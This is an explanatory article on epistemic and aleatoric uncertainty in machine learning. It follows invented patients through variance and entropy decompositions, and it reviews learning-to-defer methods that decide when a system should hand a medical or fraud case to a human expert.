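# Communicating epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty when an AI system defers to human experts

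## What are the two kinds of uncertainty, and what is deferral?

Deferral means that an automated system hands the decision on a case to a human expert. A hospital might run a machine-learning system that recommends treatment for most patients and passes the rest to a doctor. Something about the cases the doctor receives is uncertain, and researchers usually sort the sources of that uncertainty into two kinds, epistemic and aleatoric. Two invented patients show the difference.

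Ruth has a common illness. The system's training data hold thousands of records of people like her, and half of those people recovered. Carl has a rare illness, and the training data contain almost nobody like him. The system gives both of them a 50% chance of recovery. Another thousand records would change Ruth's estimate little, because it already rests on plenty of data. Carl's 50% mostly reflects the lack of data. Nearly all people with his illness may recover, or hardly any may, and a handful of records could show which.

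Ruth's uncertainty is aleatoric, which means it comes from variation in the outcome that remains however many examples anyone collects, as long as the set of measured variables stays the same. Carl's is mostly epistemic, which means it comes from the system's lack of knowledge and could shrink with more examples or a better model. Total uncertainty is the system's uncertainty about an outcome before it is split into the two kinds. *It's all in your head* (2026) explains that the names come from the Latin *alea*, a dice game, and the Greek *episteme*, knowledge.

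*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) contrasts guessing the result of a coin toss with guessing whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but can look up only the meaning of the word.

Their account also explains why the definition of epistemic uncertainty mentions a better model as well as more examples. The training data may be too sparse to identify the best model among those the designers allowed, or none of the allowed models may be able to represent the real process, which statisticians call misspecification. More examples fix sparse data but not misspecification. *Position* (2025) describes a disagreement among researchers about whether the remaining error is epistemic or aleatoric.

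### Why one probability cannot carry both kinds

A single probability does not show the difference between Ruth and Carl. Hüllermeier and Waegeman explain why with a calculation about a coin. Suppose a gambler knows that a coin is fair. Her probability of heads is 1/2. Now suppose she knows nothing about the coin and treats every possible bias, from always tails to always heads, as equally likely. Her probability of heads is the average over all those biases, which is also 1/2, so the probability alone does not reveal her ignorance.

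The problem also arises at probabilities other than 50%, because how close a probability is to 50% doesn't show how well founded it is. In an example from Kull and Flach, a weather forecaster can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, while her best estimate of 20% may be unreliable because she has little data.

Calibration, the usual check on a system's probabilities, does not distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about half of the patients it gives a 50% chance of recovery do recover. Suppose it gives that chance to a hundred patients like Ruth, of whom fifty recover, and to a hundred patients like Carl, each with a different rare illness. Half of those illnesses are nearly always survivable and half nearly never, so about fifty of the patients like Carl also recover. The system is well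 calibrated on both groups, even though a much sharper prediction was possible for every patient like Carl.

To distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty, a system needs a distribution over the probabilities of recovery that might be right, in addition to a single probability. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (Belaid, Rabus and Hüllermeier, 2026) compares three types of output. A system that outputs only "recovers" or "does not recover" expresses no uncertainty. One that outputs a single probability can express aleatoric uncertainty, and one that outputs a distribution over probabilities can also express epistemic uncertainty. In practice, the distribution is often a finite list of probabilities from an ensemble, a set of models trained for the same task. Engineers use the disagreement among these probabilities to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

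### The law of total variance

Given such a list, a standard identity from probability theory splits the total uncertainty. Let Y be 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not, and let Θ be the true probability of recovery for patients with these measurements. The system has only a spread of candidate values for Θ. If Θ were known to equal θ, the variance of Y would be θ(1 − θ), which is zero when the outcome is certain and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at θ = 0.5.

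In words, the law of total variance runs as follows. The total variance of the outcome equals the average of the variances that would remain if the true probability were known, plus the variance of the candidate probabilities themselves. In symbols:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | Θ)] + Var(E[Y | Θ])

where E stands for an average over the candidate values of Θ. For a yes/no outcome this becomes

Var(Y) = E[Θ(1 − Θ)] + Var(Θ).

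*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) treats the left-hand side as total uncertainty, the average of Θ(1 − Θ) as the aleatoric part and the variance of Θ as the epistemic part. This split predates its use on yes/no outcomes, and *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) credits Depeweg and colleagues with formalising it in 2018.

If m is the average of the candidate probabilities, the aleatoric term is m − E[Θ²] and the epistemic term is E[Θ²] − m². They add up to m(1 − m), which confirms the identity and shows that the total depends only on the average probability. Any ensemble whose average is 0.5 has a total variance of 0.25, whatever its members output individually, so telling the two kinds of uncertainty apart requires knowing how that 0.25 divides between the two terms.

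| Probabilities from the ensemble members | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Half 0.99, half 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.0099 | 0.2401 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.1667 | 0.0833 |

The top row shows Ruth's case. Every member outputs 0.5, so the aleatoric term is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the epistemic term is zero because the members agree. The middle row shows an extreme version of Carl's case. Each member's prediction is nearly certain, so the aleatoric term is only 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. But each prediction is 0.49 away from the average, so the epistemic term is 0.49 squared, or 0.2401.

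The bottom row is the gambler who knows nothing about her coin, and it may come as a surprise. Total ignorance about the probability still puts two thirds of the variance in the aleatoric column. The reason is that most of the biases she thinks possible are middling ones, under which the toss really would be hard to call. A large aleatoric figure can therefore stand next to an almost complete lack of knowledge, because the figure is itself an average over what the system has not ruled out. (Whether variance is the right yardstick is one of the disputed points; many researchers use entropy instead.)

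Sale and colleagues give the same numbers a more practical interpretation, as prediction error. Suppose we measure the system's error as the squared gap between its stated probability and the outcome. At 0.5, the error is 0.25 for both Ruth and Carl. If somebody then revealed the true probability, the expected error for Ruth would stay at 0.25, because her true probability is 0.5. For Carl, the system could move to 0.99 or 0.01, and the expected error would fall to 0.0099. Epistemic variance is the expected reduction in error from learning the true probability.

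### "Irreducible" depends on what has been measured

Aleatoric uncertainty, which textbooks often call irreducible, is irreducible only for a fixed set of measured variables. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two classes of data points that overlap when only one feature describes them. More data points won't reduce the uncertainty in the overlapping region, but adding a second feature separates the classes completely. They cite the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who similarly argue that an uncertainty can count as aleatoric under one model and epistemic under another.

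Suppose that a blood marker, which the hospital does not yet measure, divides patients like Ruth into two equal groups. In one group 99% recover, and in the other 1% do. As long as nobody measures the marker, Ruth's variance of 0.25 is wholly aleatoric, and ten thousand more records without the marker will not reduce it.

Then the hospital starts measuring the marker, and Ruth tests positive. The system has no records that link the marker to recovery, so even if its designers tell it that the marker matters, a positive result might mean a 99% chance of recovery or a 1% chance. Her variance now splits into 0.0099 aleatoric and 0.2401 epistemic, as Carl's does. The total is unchanged, but most of it has moved from aleatoric to epistemic. The epistemic part shrinks toward zero only as the system gets more records that include the marker.

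That is an idealised case of a general trade-off. A new measurement can remove noise that more examples cannot, but a model with more variables is harder to fit and needs more data. Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025) say in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that an extra feature often lowers aleatoric uncertainty but raises epistemic uncertainty.

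Social scientists meet the same problem when they try to predict how people's lives will go. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, argue that claims of irreducibility are "entirely conditional on information sets", and they note that researchers have only recently become able to collect some kinds of data, such as epigenetic measurements. The amount of chance also depends on the outcome being predicted, so it differs between whether someone will have a child and when she will have one. Yan and Rahal conclude that nobody can be sure of having removed all the reducible error, which makes "aleatoric" a provisional label in any field where a better test might turn up. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls the labels "functional rather than metaphysical", because the analyst chooses where to draw the boundary. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026)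 accepts this for most practical purposes but makes an exception for fundamental physics, where the theory itself can contain randomness that no richer model would resolve. That exception rarely applies to prediction problems in hospitals.

"Reducible" needs a similar qualification, because whether more data reduces the uncertainty depends on which examples one collects. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example in which all the training data come from one region and the question concerns another. Outcomes in the training region are fair coin flips, which carry no information about the hidden fact that outcomes in the other region depend on. No amount of data from the training region helps, but a single observation from the other region can resolve the uncertainty.

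Carl fits this pattern. Suppose his illness has a recovery rate of either 99% or 1%, with equal probability. Adding a million records of patients like Ruth would leave his epistemic variance at 0.2401. But if one other patient with Carl's illness recovers, the probability of the higher rate rises from 50% to 99% by Bayes' rule, and the epistemic variance drops to about 0.0095. A hospital that gathers more of its usual data may therefore not reduce its epistemic uncertainty.

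### Deferral, abstention and the missing information

Abstention is broader than deferral. A system abstains when it gives no prediction or recommendation, whether or not anyone else takes over the case. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) surveys both, and describes two types of abstention that correspond to the two kinds of uncertainty. In ambiguity rejection, the system withholds a prediction where the classes overlap, as they do for Ruth. In novelty rejection, it withholds a prediction for a case far from its training data, such as Carl's. For example, one system in the survey makes no predictions for patients younger than those in its training data.

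In learning to defer, developers train a system to choose between deciding a case itself and deferring to an expert, taking into account how well the expert does. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), the best such rule is to defer when the system's expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking. High uncertainty is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for deferral. The system may keep Ruth's case, despite its high variance, if no doctor could predict her recovery any better.

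But the doctor may well do better. Ruggieri and Pugnana note that human experts can draw on knowledge and features that the model lacks, such as the results of additional medical tests. If Ruth's doctor has the marker result and knows what it means, most of the 0.25 that counts as chance for the system is not chance for the doctor. An aleatoric label describes what is uncertain given the variables the system measures, so a doctor who takes it as a statement about Ruth herself could give up too early.

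Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant that the kind of uncertainty may not matter when an agent has to decide on the spot, because a 50% chance then has the same effect on the decision whichever kind it reflects. They add that people can often refuse or delay a decision, or act specifically to reduce the uncertainty. A doctor who receives a deferred case often has these options. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2021) therefore proposes sending the expert a justification along with the case, built from the same law of total variance.

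Without a reason for the deferral, the doctor sees only the word "defer" on both Ruth's file and Carl's. She can't tell whether the patient's outcome is a toss-up given everything measured so far, or whether the system had almost no information on which to base a prediction. The open questions are whether a system can distinguish these cases reliably enough for her to believe it, and whether knowing the difference would help her treat the patient better.

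## When should a system hand a case to an expert, and does the kind of uncertainty matter?

How much a doctor can infer from a deferral depends on the rule that triggered it. The oldest such rule is Chow's, which C. K. Chow analysed in 1970. It assigns a penalty of 1 to a wrong prediction, 0 to a right one, and a fixed amount c to every case the system declines to predict, whoever handles the case afterwards. If the system's most likely answer has probability p, predicting has an expected penalty of 1 − p, so the system should abstain when 1 − p is greater than c. With c set at 0.1, it predicts only when p is at least 0.9.

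The system gives both Ruth and Carl a 50% chance of recovery, so Chow's rule rejects both. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) calls this classical rule aleatoric because it defines the optimal predictor using the true distribution of the data, as if nothing remained to learn. The paper instead proposes abstaining when expected regret is high. Regret is the amount by which the system's error exceeds that of the best predictor anyone could build from the same variables.

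Ruth's regret is zero, since even the best predictor would be wrong about patients like her half the time. Carl's recovery rate is either 99% or 1%. Whichever outcome the system predicts for him, it has a 50% chance of being wrong, while a predictor that used the true rate would be wrong 1% of the time, so his expected regret is 0.49. A system that abstained whenever expected regret exceeded 0.1 would make a prediction for Ruth but not for Carl.

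This rule uses the distinction directly, but a measure of epistemic uncertainty that suits one decision may not suit another. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual scores do not match the best decision rules even for spotting unfamiliar inputs and choosing which examples to label, the two tasks on which researchers normally test them. For deferral, neither Chow's rule nor the regret rule accounts for how well the person who receives the case will do.

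### Adding the expert to the calculation

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced learning to defer to fill that gap, and Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, put it in a form that many later methods build on. Each training record holds a patient's measurements x, the true outcome y and the decision m that the expert made. The system has two parts. A classifier h predicts the outcome, and a rejector r outputs 1 to defer the case or 0 to keep it. If a mistake costs 1 and asking the expert costs c, the loss on one case is

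(1 − r(x)) · [h(x) ≠ y] + r(x) · ([m ≠ y] + c)

where a square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. A kept case costs whatever the system's mistake costs. A deferred case costs whatever the expert's mistake costs, plus the charge for asking. Replacing everything in the expert's bracket with a constant gives Chow's problem again.

Training aims to make the average loss as small as possible. Since each case adds its own term to that average, the best policy sends each case to whichever side has the lower expected cost. The system should defer when

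P(system wrong | x) > P(expert wrong | x) + c.

Suppose the system is wrong half the time about some group of patients, and that each error counts as a loss of 1 and each consultation with the expert as a loss of 0.1. If the expert is also wrong half the time, the expected loss is 0.5 for keeping a case and 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 for deferring it, so the system should keep it. If the expert is wrong only 10% of the time, the expected loss from deferring falls to 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the system should defer. Deferring is better whenever the expert's error rate is below 40%.

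Much less uncertain cases can also be worth deferring. If the system is wrong 15% of the time and the expert 2%, keeping costs 0.15 and deferring costs 0.12. A hospital that simply sent its doctors the most uncertain cases could miss these. (The rule covers one decision at a time. As *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* explains, when early errors are irreversible the timing of a deferral matters as well.)

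### Where the expert's advantage comes from

The optimal rule contains no term for the kind of uncertainty. The kind still matters, because it affects how an expert could do better than the system. The gap between their error rates splits into two parts:

system's error − expert's error = (system's error − best possible error) + (best possible error − expert's error)

where "best possible" means the error of the best predictor that uses only the variables the system measures. The part in the first bracket is the system's regret, which comes from its lack of knowledge. The part in the second bracket can be positive only if the expert has information that the system lacks. An expert who works from the same variables can at best match the best predictor, and may well do worse.

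For Ruth, the system's regret is zero, so deferral can help only if her doctor has extra information, such as the blood marker result. A doctor can help Carl without a new measurement if she has treated his illness before and knows whether people usually survive it. The table shows these cases with a penalty of 0.1 for asking the doctor.

| Case | Cost of keeping | Doctor's error | Cost of deferring | Best choice |
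|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, doctor has the same measurements | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | Keep |
| Ruth, doctor has the marker result and can interpret it | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.11 | Defer |
| Carl, doctor has never met his illness | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | Keep |
| Carl, doctor knows his illness | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.11 | Defer |

Either patient's case may or may not be worth handing over, so the kind of uncertainty alone doesn't settle the decision. It does indicate which doctor would be useful. Ruth needs one who has another test result, and Carl needs one with experience of rare illnesses.

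Epistemic uncertainty also makes the rule harder to apply, because the system has to estimate both error rates. It has few records of patients like Carl, so it also has almost no record of how well doctors judge them. Its comparison of the two error rates is therefore least reliable for the kinds of patients it has the fewest records of.

### Training a system to apply the rule

The loss above is hard to minimise directly because it counts mistakes. A training algorithm changes a network's parameters in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss. A small step usually changes no decisions, so the count stays the same and doesn't show which direction would lower it. Engineers therefore train the network with a surrogate loss, a smoother function that replaces the count. A good surrogate is consistent, which means that with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising it leads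 to the same decisions as minimising the count. According to Mozannar and Sontag, the loss that Madras and colleagues used is not consistent.

Mozannar and Sontag's solution treats "defer" as one more possible answer. For a patient who may or may not recover, the network outputs three scores that add up to 1, one for each outcome and one for deferral. The loss on a training record is

−log(score of the true outcome) − [expert was right] · log(score of "defer")

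On records where the expert was wrong, the second term is zero and the network learns to predict the outcome in the ordinary way. On records where the expert was right, the loss rewards higher scores for both the true outcome and "defer", but the scores share a fixed total, so raising one leaves less for the other. Mozannar and Sontag prove that, when the loss is at its minimum, the scores are proportional to the probabilities of the outcomes and to the expert's probability of being right. If a patient's two possible outcomes are equally likely and the expert is right 90% of the time, the proportions are 0.5 to 0.5 to 0.9, which gives scores of 0.26, 0.26 and 0.47. "Defer" has the highest score, so the system defers. If the expert were right only 30% of the time, the deferral score would be 0.23 and the system would keep the case. A more general version of the loss can include a penalty for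 consulting the expert. It weights each answer by how far its penalty falls below the largest one.

A doctor who saw the deferral score of 0.47 on a screen could easily mistake it for the system's chance of being wrong or the expert's chance of being right.

A seemingly simpler method is to train the classifier by itself and afterwards compare its confidence with an estimate of the expert's accuracy. This works if the classifier can represent any pattern, but it can fail otherwise. Mozannar and Sontag construct an example with two groups of cases, where the expert is always right about the larger group and the classifier can separate outcomes only with a straight line. A line trained on all the cases fits neither group. If the classifier and the rejector are trained together, the rejector sends the larger group to the expert and the line can fit the smaller group well.

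Joint training therefore reserves a limited model's capacity for the cases where it is most needed. But the model may predict badly for the deferred group because it wasn't trained to predict well for them. Its uncertainty about those patients would then reflect how training divided cases between the model and the expert, and a doctor would be wrong to conclude that the patients were hard to diagnose.

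### Ranking cases by uncertainty that favours the expert

Retraining a large model can be very expensive, so engineers often leave it unchanged and train only a rule for when to defer. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, do this by comparing two reweighted versions of the data. One gives more weight to cases the model handles well, and the other to cases the expert handles well. The system defers a case if its weight in the model's version is small enough relative to its weight in the expert's version.

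In the variant they recommend for practical use, a case's weight is the average of exp(−loss/γ) over its possible outcomes, up to a constant shared by all cases, where γ controls how quickly the weight falls as the loss grows. If an error has a loss of 1, a correct answer has a loss of 0 and γ is 1, the weight is 1 − 0.632 × (probability of error).

In an invented example, one scan is equally likely to be healthy or diseased. The model and the expert are each wrong half the time, so their weights are equal and the ratio of the model's weight to the expert's is 1. A second scan is 80% likely to be diseased, but the model has learned badly and predicts "healthy", while the expert predicts "diseased". The model is wrong 80% of the time, which gives a weight of 0.49, and the expert is wrong 20% of the time, which gives 0.87. The ratio is 0.57, so the system would defer the second scan before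 the first, even though the second scan's outcome is less uncertain.

Soen and colleagues connect this ranking with a version of Chow's rule that first raises the probability of each outcome the expert would predict correctly and lowers the others. This altered rule defers cases whose labels are "ambiguous in a way that favors the expert". They prove that, with suitable thresholds, the density-ratio rule never defers a case that the altered Chow's rule would keep, though it may keep some that the altered rule would defer. In their experiments, the method was competitive with common alternatives, held up better when they corrupted the data in various ways, and worked at different deferral rates without retraining.

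The result does not sort cases into epistemic and aleatoric, though, because the ranking adds the expert's advantage to the theorem's label uncertainty, which is aleatoric. The theory also treats the expert as a second predictor that uses the same variables as the model. Such an expert has no marker result to consult, so any advantage must come from the model's shortcomings, as it does on the second scan. The theory therefore doesn't cover Ruth's doctor, who has a test result the system never received.

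### Feeding uncertainty estimates into deferral

Other researchers give the deferral mechanism an explicit estimate of uncertainty. In an early example, *Incorporating Uncertainty in Learning to Defer Algorithms for Safe Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2021) trained an ensemble of 50 networks for each diagnostic task, and then a smaller network that chose between giving a diagnosis and deferring. The smaller network received the 50 probabilities and two summary numbers. The ensemble entropy is large when the individual probabilities are far from 0 and 1, and the diagnostic entropy is large when the networks split evenly over which diagnosis to give.

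They compared this with a standard learning-to-defer network that had no uncertainty inputs, on hospital discharge summaries, insurance records and chest X-rays. The table shows how many patients each system had to defer to reach the same F1 score on the patients it kept. (The F1 score runs from 0 to 1, and falls when a system misses true cases or raises false alarms.)

| Diagnosis | F1 score on kept patients | Deferred without uncertainty inputs | Deferred with them |
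|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.88 | 55% | 38% |
| Any comorbidity | 0.82 | 54% | 49% |
| Fluid around the lung | 0.96 | 69% | 36% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.84 | 75% | 51% |

These savings in doctors' time are large, but the uncertainty estimates may not account for all of them. The new system used 50 networks and the standard one used only one, so part of the gain could come from the ensemble's better predictions.

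Liu and colleagues also tried deferring every patient whose diagnostic entropy exceeded a threshold. For heart attacks, this did nearly as well as their full method. For comorbidities, the 50 networks were unanimous about 86% of patients, so the threshold could never defer more than 14%, and the F1 score rose only from 0.70 to 0.73. A threshold on disagreement can't catch mistakes that all the networks share, and on the X-rays the networks were unanimous about every patient, including those they got wrong.

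Liu and colleagues describe both summary numbers as measures of epistemic uncertainty, but the ensemble entropy can be much higher for a patient whose uncertainty is aleatoric than for one whose uncertainty is epistemic. Their formula yields 17.3 if all 50 networks give Ruth a probability of 0.5, but 1.4 if half of them give Carl 0.99 and half give him 0.01. They also had no data on how well doctors did with individual patients. They assumed the same penalty for every deferral, and they calculated the overall scores as if doctors diagnosed every deferred patient correctly. In effect, the system learned an elaborate form of Chow's rule, with no information about which patients a doctor would help most.

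### Does learned deferral survive a change in the data?

*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) points out that learned deferral needs many labelled examples, including experts' own decisions, and that the resulting system is closely tied to the experts who supplied them. A threshold on uncertainty needs no such records. In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) suspected that a threshold would also work better under distribution shift, when the cases a system receives differ from those it was trained on.

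They tested two learned methods, one designed by Liu and colleagues, against five uncertainty thresholds. The task was to detect glaucoma, an eye disease that damages nerve fibres, in 101,442 photographs of the retina, about 3% of which showed the disease. A good method should defer the images it would misclassify, so accuracy on the remaining images should rise as it defers more. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on diseased eyes and on healthy ones.

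On ordinary test images, both learned methods improved at first as they deferred more, but one began to get worse at a deferral rate of about 15% and the other at about 40%. Tiny changes in the cost setting caused big jumps in how much they deferred. Liu and colleagues' design had also learned the shortcut of deferring mostly images of diseased eyes, whether or not it would have classified them correctly.

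Three of the uncertainty methods improved steadily as they deferred more. The simplest used only how close a single network's probability was to 0.5. The other two, a Bayesian neural network and SWAG, each drew ten versions of a network from a distribution over its weights and measured the variance of their outputs, which corresponds to the epistemic term in the law of total variance. Monte Carlo dropout used the same variance, with ten versions made by randomly switching off parts of one network, but it became less accurate the more it deferred.

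Wundram and Baumgartner then blurred the test images or added random noise to them. Blur made little difference. With noise, Liu and colleagues' design consistently deferred images it had classified correctly, and only SWAG and the Bayesian network still deferred appropriately. The Bayesian network's variances were so small that setting a threshold would have meant adjusting the fourth or fifth decimal place. On real photographs from a camera not represented in the training data, no model classified well enough for a meaningful test of deferral.

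There is some evidence that epistemic variance helps when images degrade, provided a suitable method produces it. Wundram and Baumgartner acknowledge that they tested only two learned methods on a single dataset. They do not discuss how the test favoured thresholds by measuring whether each method deferred its own likely errors, without using any doctor's decisions. The main attraction of learned deferral is that it can account for what the expert is good at, which cannot be tested without experts.

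### Using epistemic uncertainty to choose the deferral rule

If learned deferral works well on familiar cases and badly on unfamiliar ones, a system could use it only for the familiar ones. In *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026) argue for switching between deferral policies in this way, based on an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Pearson's earlier thesis of the same title (2024) describes two designs in detail.

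For each class, the switching design measures how densely the training data surround a new case. If the case lies in a sparse region for every class, it returns an empty set of plausible answers and sends the case to the available expert with the best overall record. Otherwise, it uses ordinary learning to defer, which compares the model with each expert. As a case gets further from the training data, the alternative design gradually moves the model's probabilities toward an even split and the estimate of each expert's accuracy toward that expert's past average. For a patient like Carl, it would rely on a doctor's general record because it has no record of her work on his illness.

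Pearson tested both designs on synthetic bank account applications, some of them fraudulent, after a first model had flagged the suspicious ones. He added random noise to 20% of the test cases to imitate a shift, and simulated the experts' decisions. The table gives the cost of errors per 100 cases, with five experts and 40% of cases deferred. Rejection alone means sending experts the cases least like the training data and leaving the rest to the model.

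| Noise in the altered cases | Learning to defer alone | Rejection alone | Gradual adjustment | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical features only | 5.07 | 5.36 | 4.93 | 5.06 |
| Categorical features only | 5.07 | 5.23 | 4.80 | 4.81 |
| Low, all features | 5.55 | 5.39 | 5.17 | 5.18 |
| Medium, all features | 5.84 | 5.71 | 5.41 | 5.25 |
| High, all features | 5.89 | 5.75 | 5.48 | 4.83 |

With high noise, switching cut the cost by 18% compared with learning to defer alone, well beyond the margins of error. When only the numerical features were noisy, the difference was a negligible 0.01. Switching helps because the better method depends on the noise level and deferral rate. In a larger set of 500 scenarios, learning to defer beat rejection about 94% of the time at lower noise and high deferral rates, while rejection did better about 78% of the time at medium and high noise.

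The benefit of deferral depends on people staying accurate when the data change. Sending the shifted cases to Pearson's simulated experts helped because they did better than the model on those cases. Real fraud analysts might do no better than the model on an unfamiliar application. In the table of Ruth and Carl, deferring Carl's case likewise only adds to the cost when the doctor has never seen his illness.

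### What the word "defer" tells the doctor

A system that follows the optimal rule defers when the estimated cost of keeping the case is higher than the estimated cost of asking. Ruth with a marker result and Carl with a knowledgeable doctor have identical costs, 0.50 for keeping the case and 0.11 for asking, so the doctor couldn't tell which kind of uncertainty she was dealing with even if the system displayed both costs. She also couldn't conclude from a deferral that the case was especially uncertain, since a system that is wrong 15% of the time should sometimes defer too.

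If the system uses Chow's rule or a threshold on uncertainty, its decision to defer doesn't depend on how well the doctor would judge the case, so she may receive cases she can judge no better than the system. With a shortcut like the one in the glaucoma test, where most deferred images show diseased eyes, an observant doctor will come to treat deferral as a hint that the patient has glaucoma, although nobody designed it as a diagnosis.

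The choice to defer can itself be uncertain. *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction* notes that a badly fitted rejector, the component that chooses whether to defer, can undermine the whole system. It lets the rejector output a set of options instead of a single yes or no. A set containing both "defer" and "decide" would indicate that the rejector cannot determine whether the system or the expert is more likely to be right.

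Pearson's switching design comes closest to giving a reason for deferring, because an empty set means that the case looked unlike anything in the training data. The system has already computed this when it defers, so a designer could display it. To give a reason for cases that go through the ordinary learning-to-defer route, a designer would need separate estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

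## How can a system measure the two kinds separately?

A single probability can't express epistemic uncertainty, so engineers usually estimate it by training several models or by measuring how far the patient's data is from the training data. A recent method also uses human experts' votes to improve the aleatoric estimate.

### Splitting the entropy of an ensemble

Engineers build an ensemble by training the same network several times from different random starting values, then run every copy on the new patient. A Bayesian neural network is trained only once and learns a probability distribution for each of its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Engineers then draw many sets of weights from those distributions and use each set as one member of an ensemble. Both methods produce a list of probabilities for a single patient.

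The law of total variance can divide such a list into two parts, but many researchers use entropy instead. For a yes/no outcome with probability p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

It is 0 when the outcome is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 at p = 0.5. Hüllermeier and Waegeman credit Depeweg and colleagues with using entropy to separate the two kinds:

entropy of the average probability = average entropy of the members + mutual information

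The left-hand side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the members is the aleatoric part, because that uncertainty would remain even if we knew which member was right. The mutual information is the epistemic part, which in practice engineers compute by subtracting the aleatoric part from the total.

Every member gives Ruth a probability of 0.5, so the average is 0.5 and the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each member's own entropy is also 1 bit, so all of her uncertainty is aleatoric. For Carl, half the members output 0.99 and half output 0.01. The average and the total are the same as Ruth's, but each member's entropy is only 0.08 bits. His uncertainty is therefore about 0.08 bits aleatoric and 0.92 bits epistemic.

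Mutual information also measures how much the patient's outcome would reveal about which member is right. Before anyone knows Carl's outcome, the two candidate probabilities are equally credible, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which is right. If he recovers, Bayes' rule raises the credibility of the 0.99 candidate to 99%, which leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty, so his outcome has provided 0.92 bits of information. Ruth's outcome would provide none, since every member gave it the same probability.

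### How much of total ignorance is epistemic?

For the gambler who knows nothing about her coin, the entropy split gives 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and only 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty, which is as odd as the variance split's result. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe two alternatives that avoid averaging.

One method is to keep an interval of probabilities that the system can't rule out, a simple case of what statisticians call a credal set. The lowest entropy in the interval is the aleatoric part, because at least that much uncertainty will remain whichever probability turns out to be right. The gap between the lowest and the highest entropy is the epistemic part.

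The other alternative comes from *Reliable Classification*, in which Senge, Bösner and colleagues built an early method for telling the two kinds apart in medical diagnosis. The method gives each candidate model a plausibility, which is the model's likelihood on the training data divided by that of the best-fitting model. A model that gives recovery a probability p supports recovery to the degree 2p − 1 if p is above 0.5, and to the degree 0 otherwise. Recovery is plausible if some model both fits the data and supports recovery, so the method takes the smaller of each model's plausibility and support, and the largest of these values over all models is the plausibility of recovery. It does the same for death. The epistemic score is the smaller of the two outcomes' plausibilities, and the aleatoric score is 1 minus the larger one. The difference between the two plausibilities counts as a preference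 for the more plausible outcome, so the method returns four numbers per patient, a preference for each outcome and a score for each kind of uncertainty.

For Carl, a model that outputs 0.99 and a model that outputs 0.01 fit equally well, so both outcomes have a plausibility of 0.98. For Ruth, only a model that outputs 0.5 fits, and it supports neither outcome. The table compares the three approaches, with the aleatoric figure first and the epistemic figure second.

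| Case | Ensemble entropy | Interval | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth: the probability is 0.5 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Carl: 0.99 or 0.01 (interval from 0.01 to 0.99) | 0.08 and 0.92 | 0.08 and 0.92 | 0.02 and 0.98 |
| Gambler: anything from 0 to 1 | 0.72 and 0.28 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |

The methods give the same result for Ruth and nearly the same for Carl, but opposite results for the gambler. Unlike the ensemble, the interval and plausibility methods count uncertainty as aleatoric only once the data have confirmed it, so Hüllermeier and Waegeman interpret the plausibility method's aleatoric score as a lower bound. If the coin is fair, that score rises from 0 toward 1 as the gambler tosses it, while the epistemic score falls. A display's label of "mostly aleatoric" for a patient may therefore depend as much on the designer's choice of formula as on the patient.

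Avoiding averages has drawbacks. Hüllermeier and Waegeman cite Lassiter's objection that a system which starts from the set of all possible prior beliefs can never learn, because some of those beliefs are too extreme for any finite amount of data to change. The plausibility method has to solve an optimisation problem for every new patient, though this took only about 1.5 seconds in Senge and colleagues' tests.

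Those tests used 1,199 patients who had gone to a general practitioner with chest pain, 135 of whom had coronary heart disease. Five yes/no attributes divided them into 32 possible groups. If the epistemic score works, it should be high for small groups. Senge and colleagues checked this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities always rise together and −1 when one always falls as the other rises. With a flexible model that estimated each group's risk separately, the correlation between the epistemic score and group size was −0.91. With logistic regression, it was only −0.15.

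Logistic regression assumes that each attribute has the same effect on a patient's odds whatever the other attributes are, so the model uses data from large groups to make predictions for a patient from a tiny one. The patient's low epistemic score is right if this assumption holds, but the score can't show whether it does, because it is calculated as if the assumption were true. Every epistemic estimate depends on some such assumptions, so "the system has enough data" means only that it has enough if those assumptions are correct.

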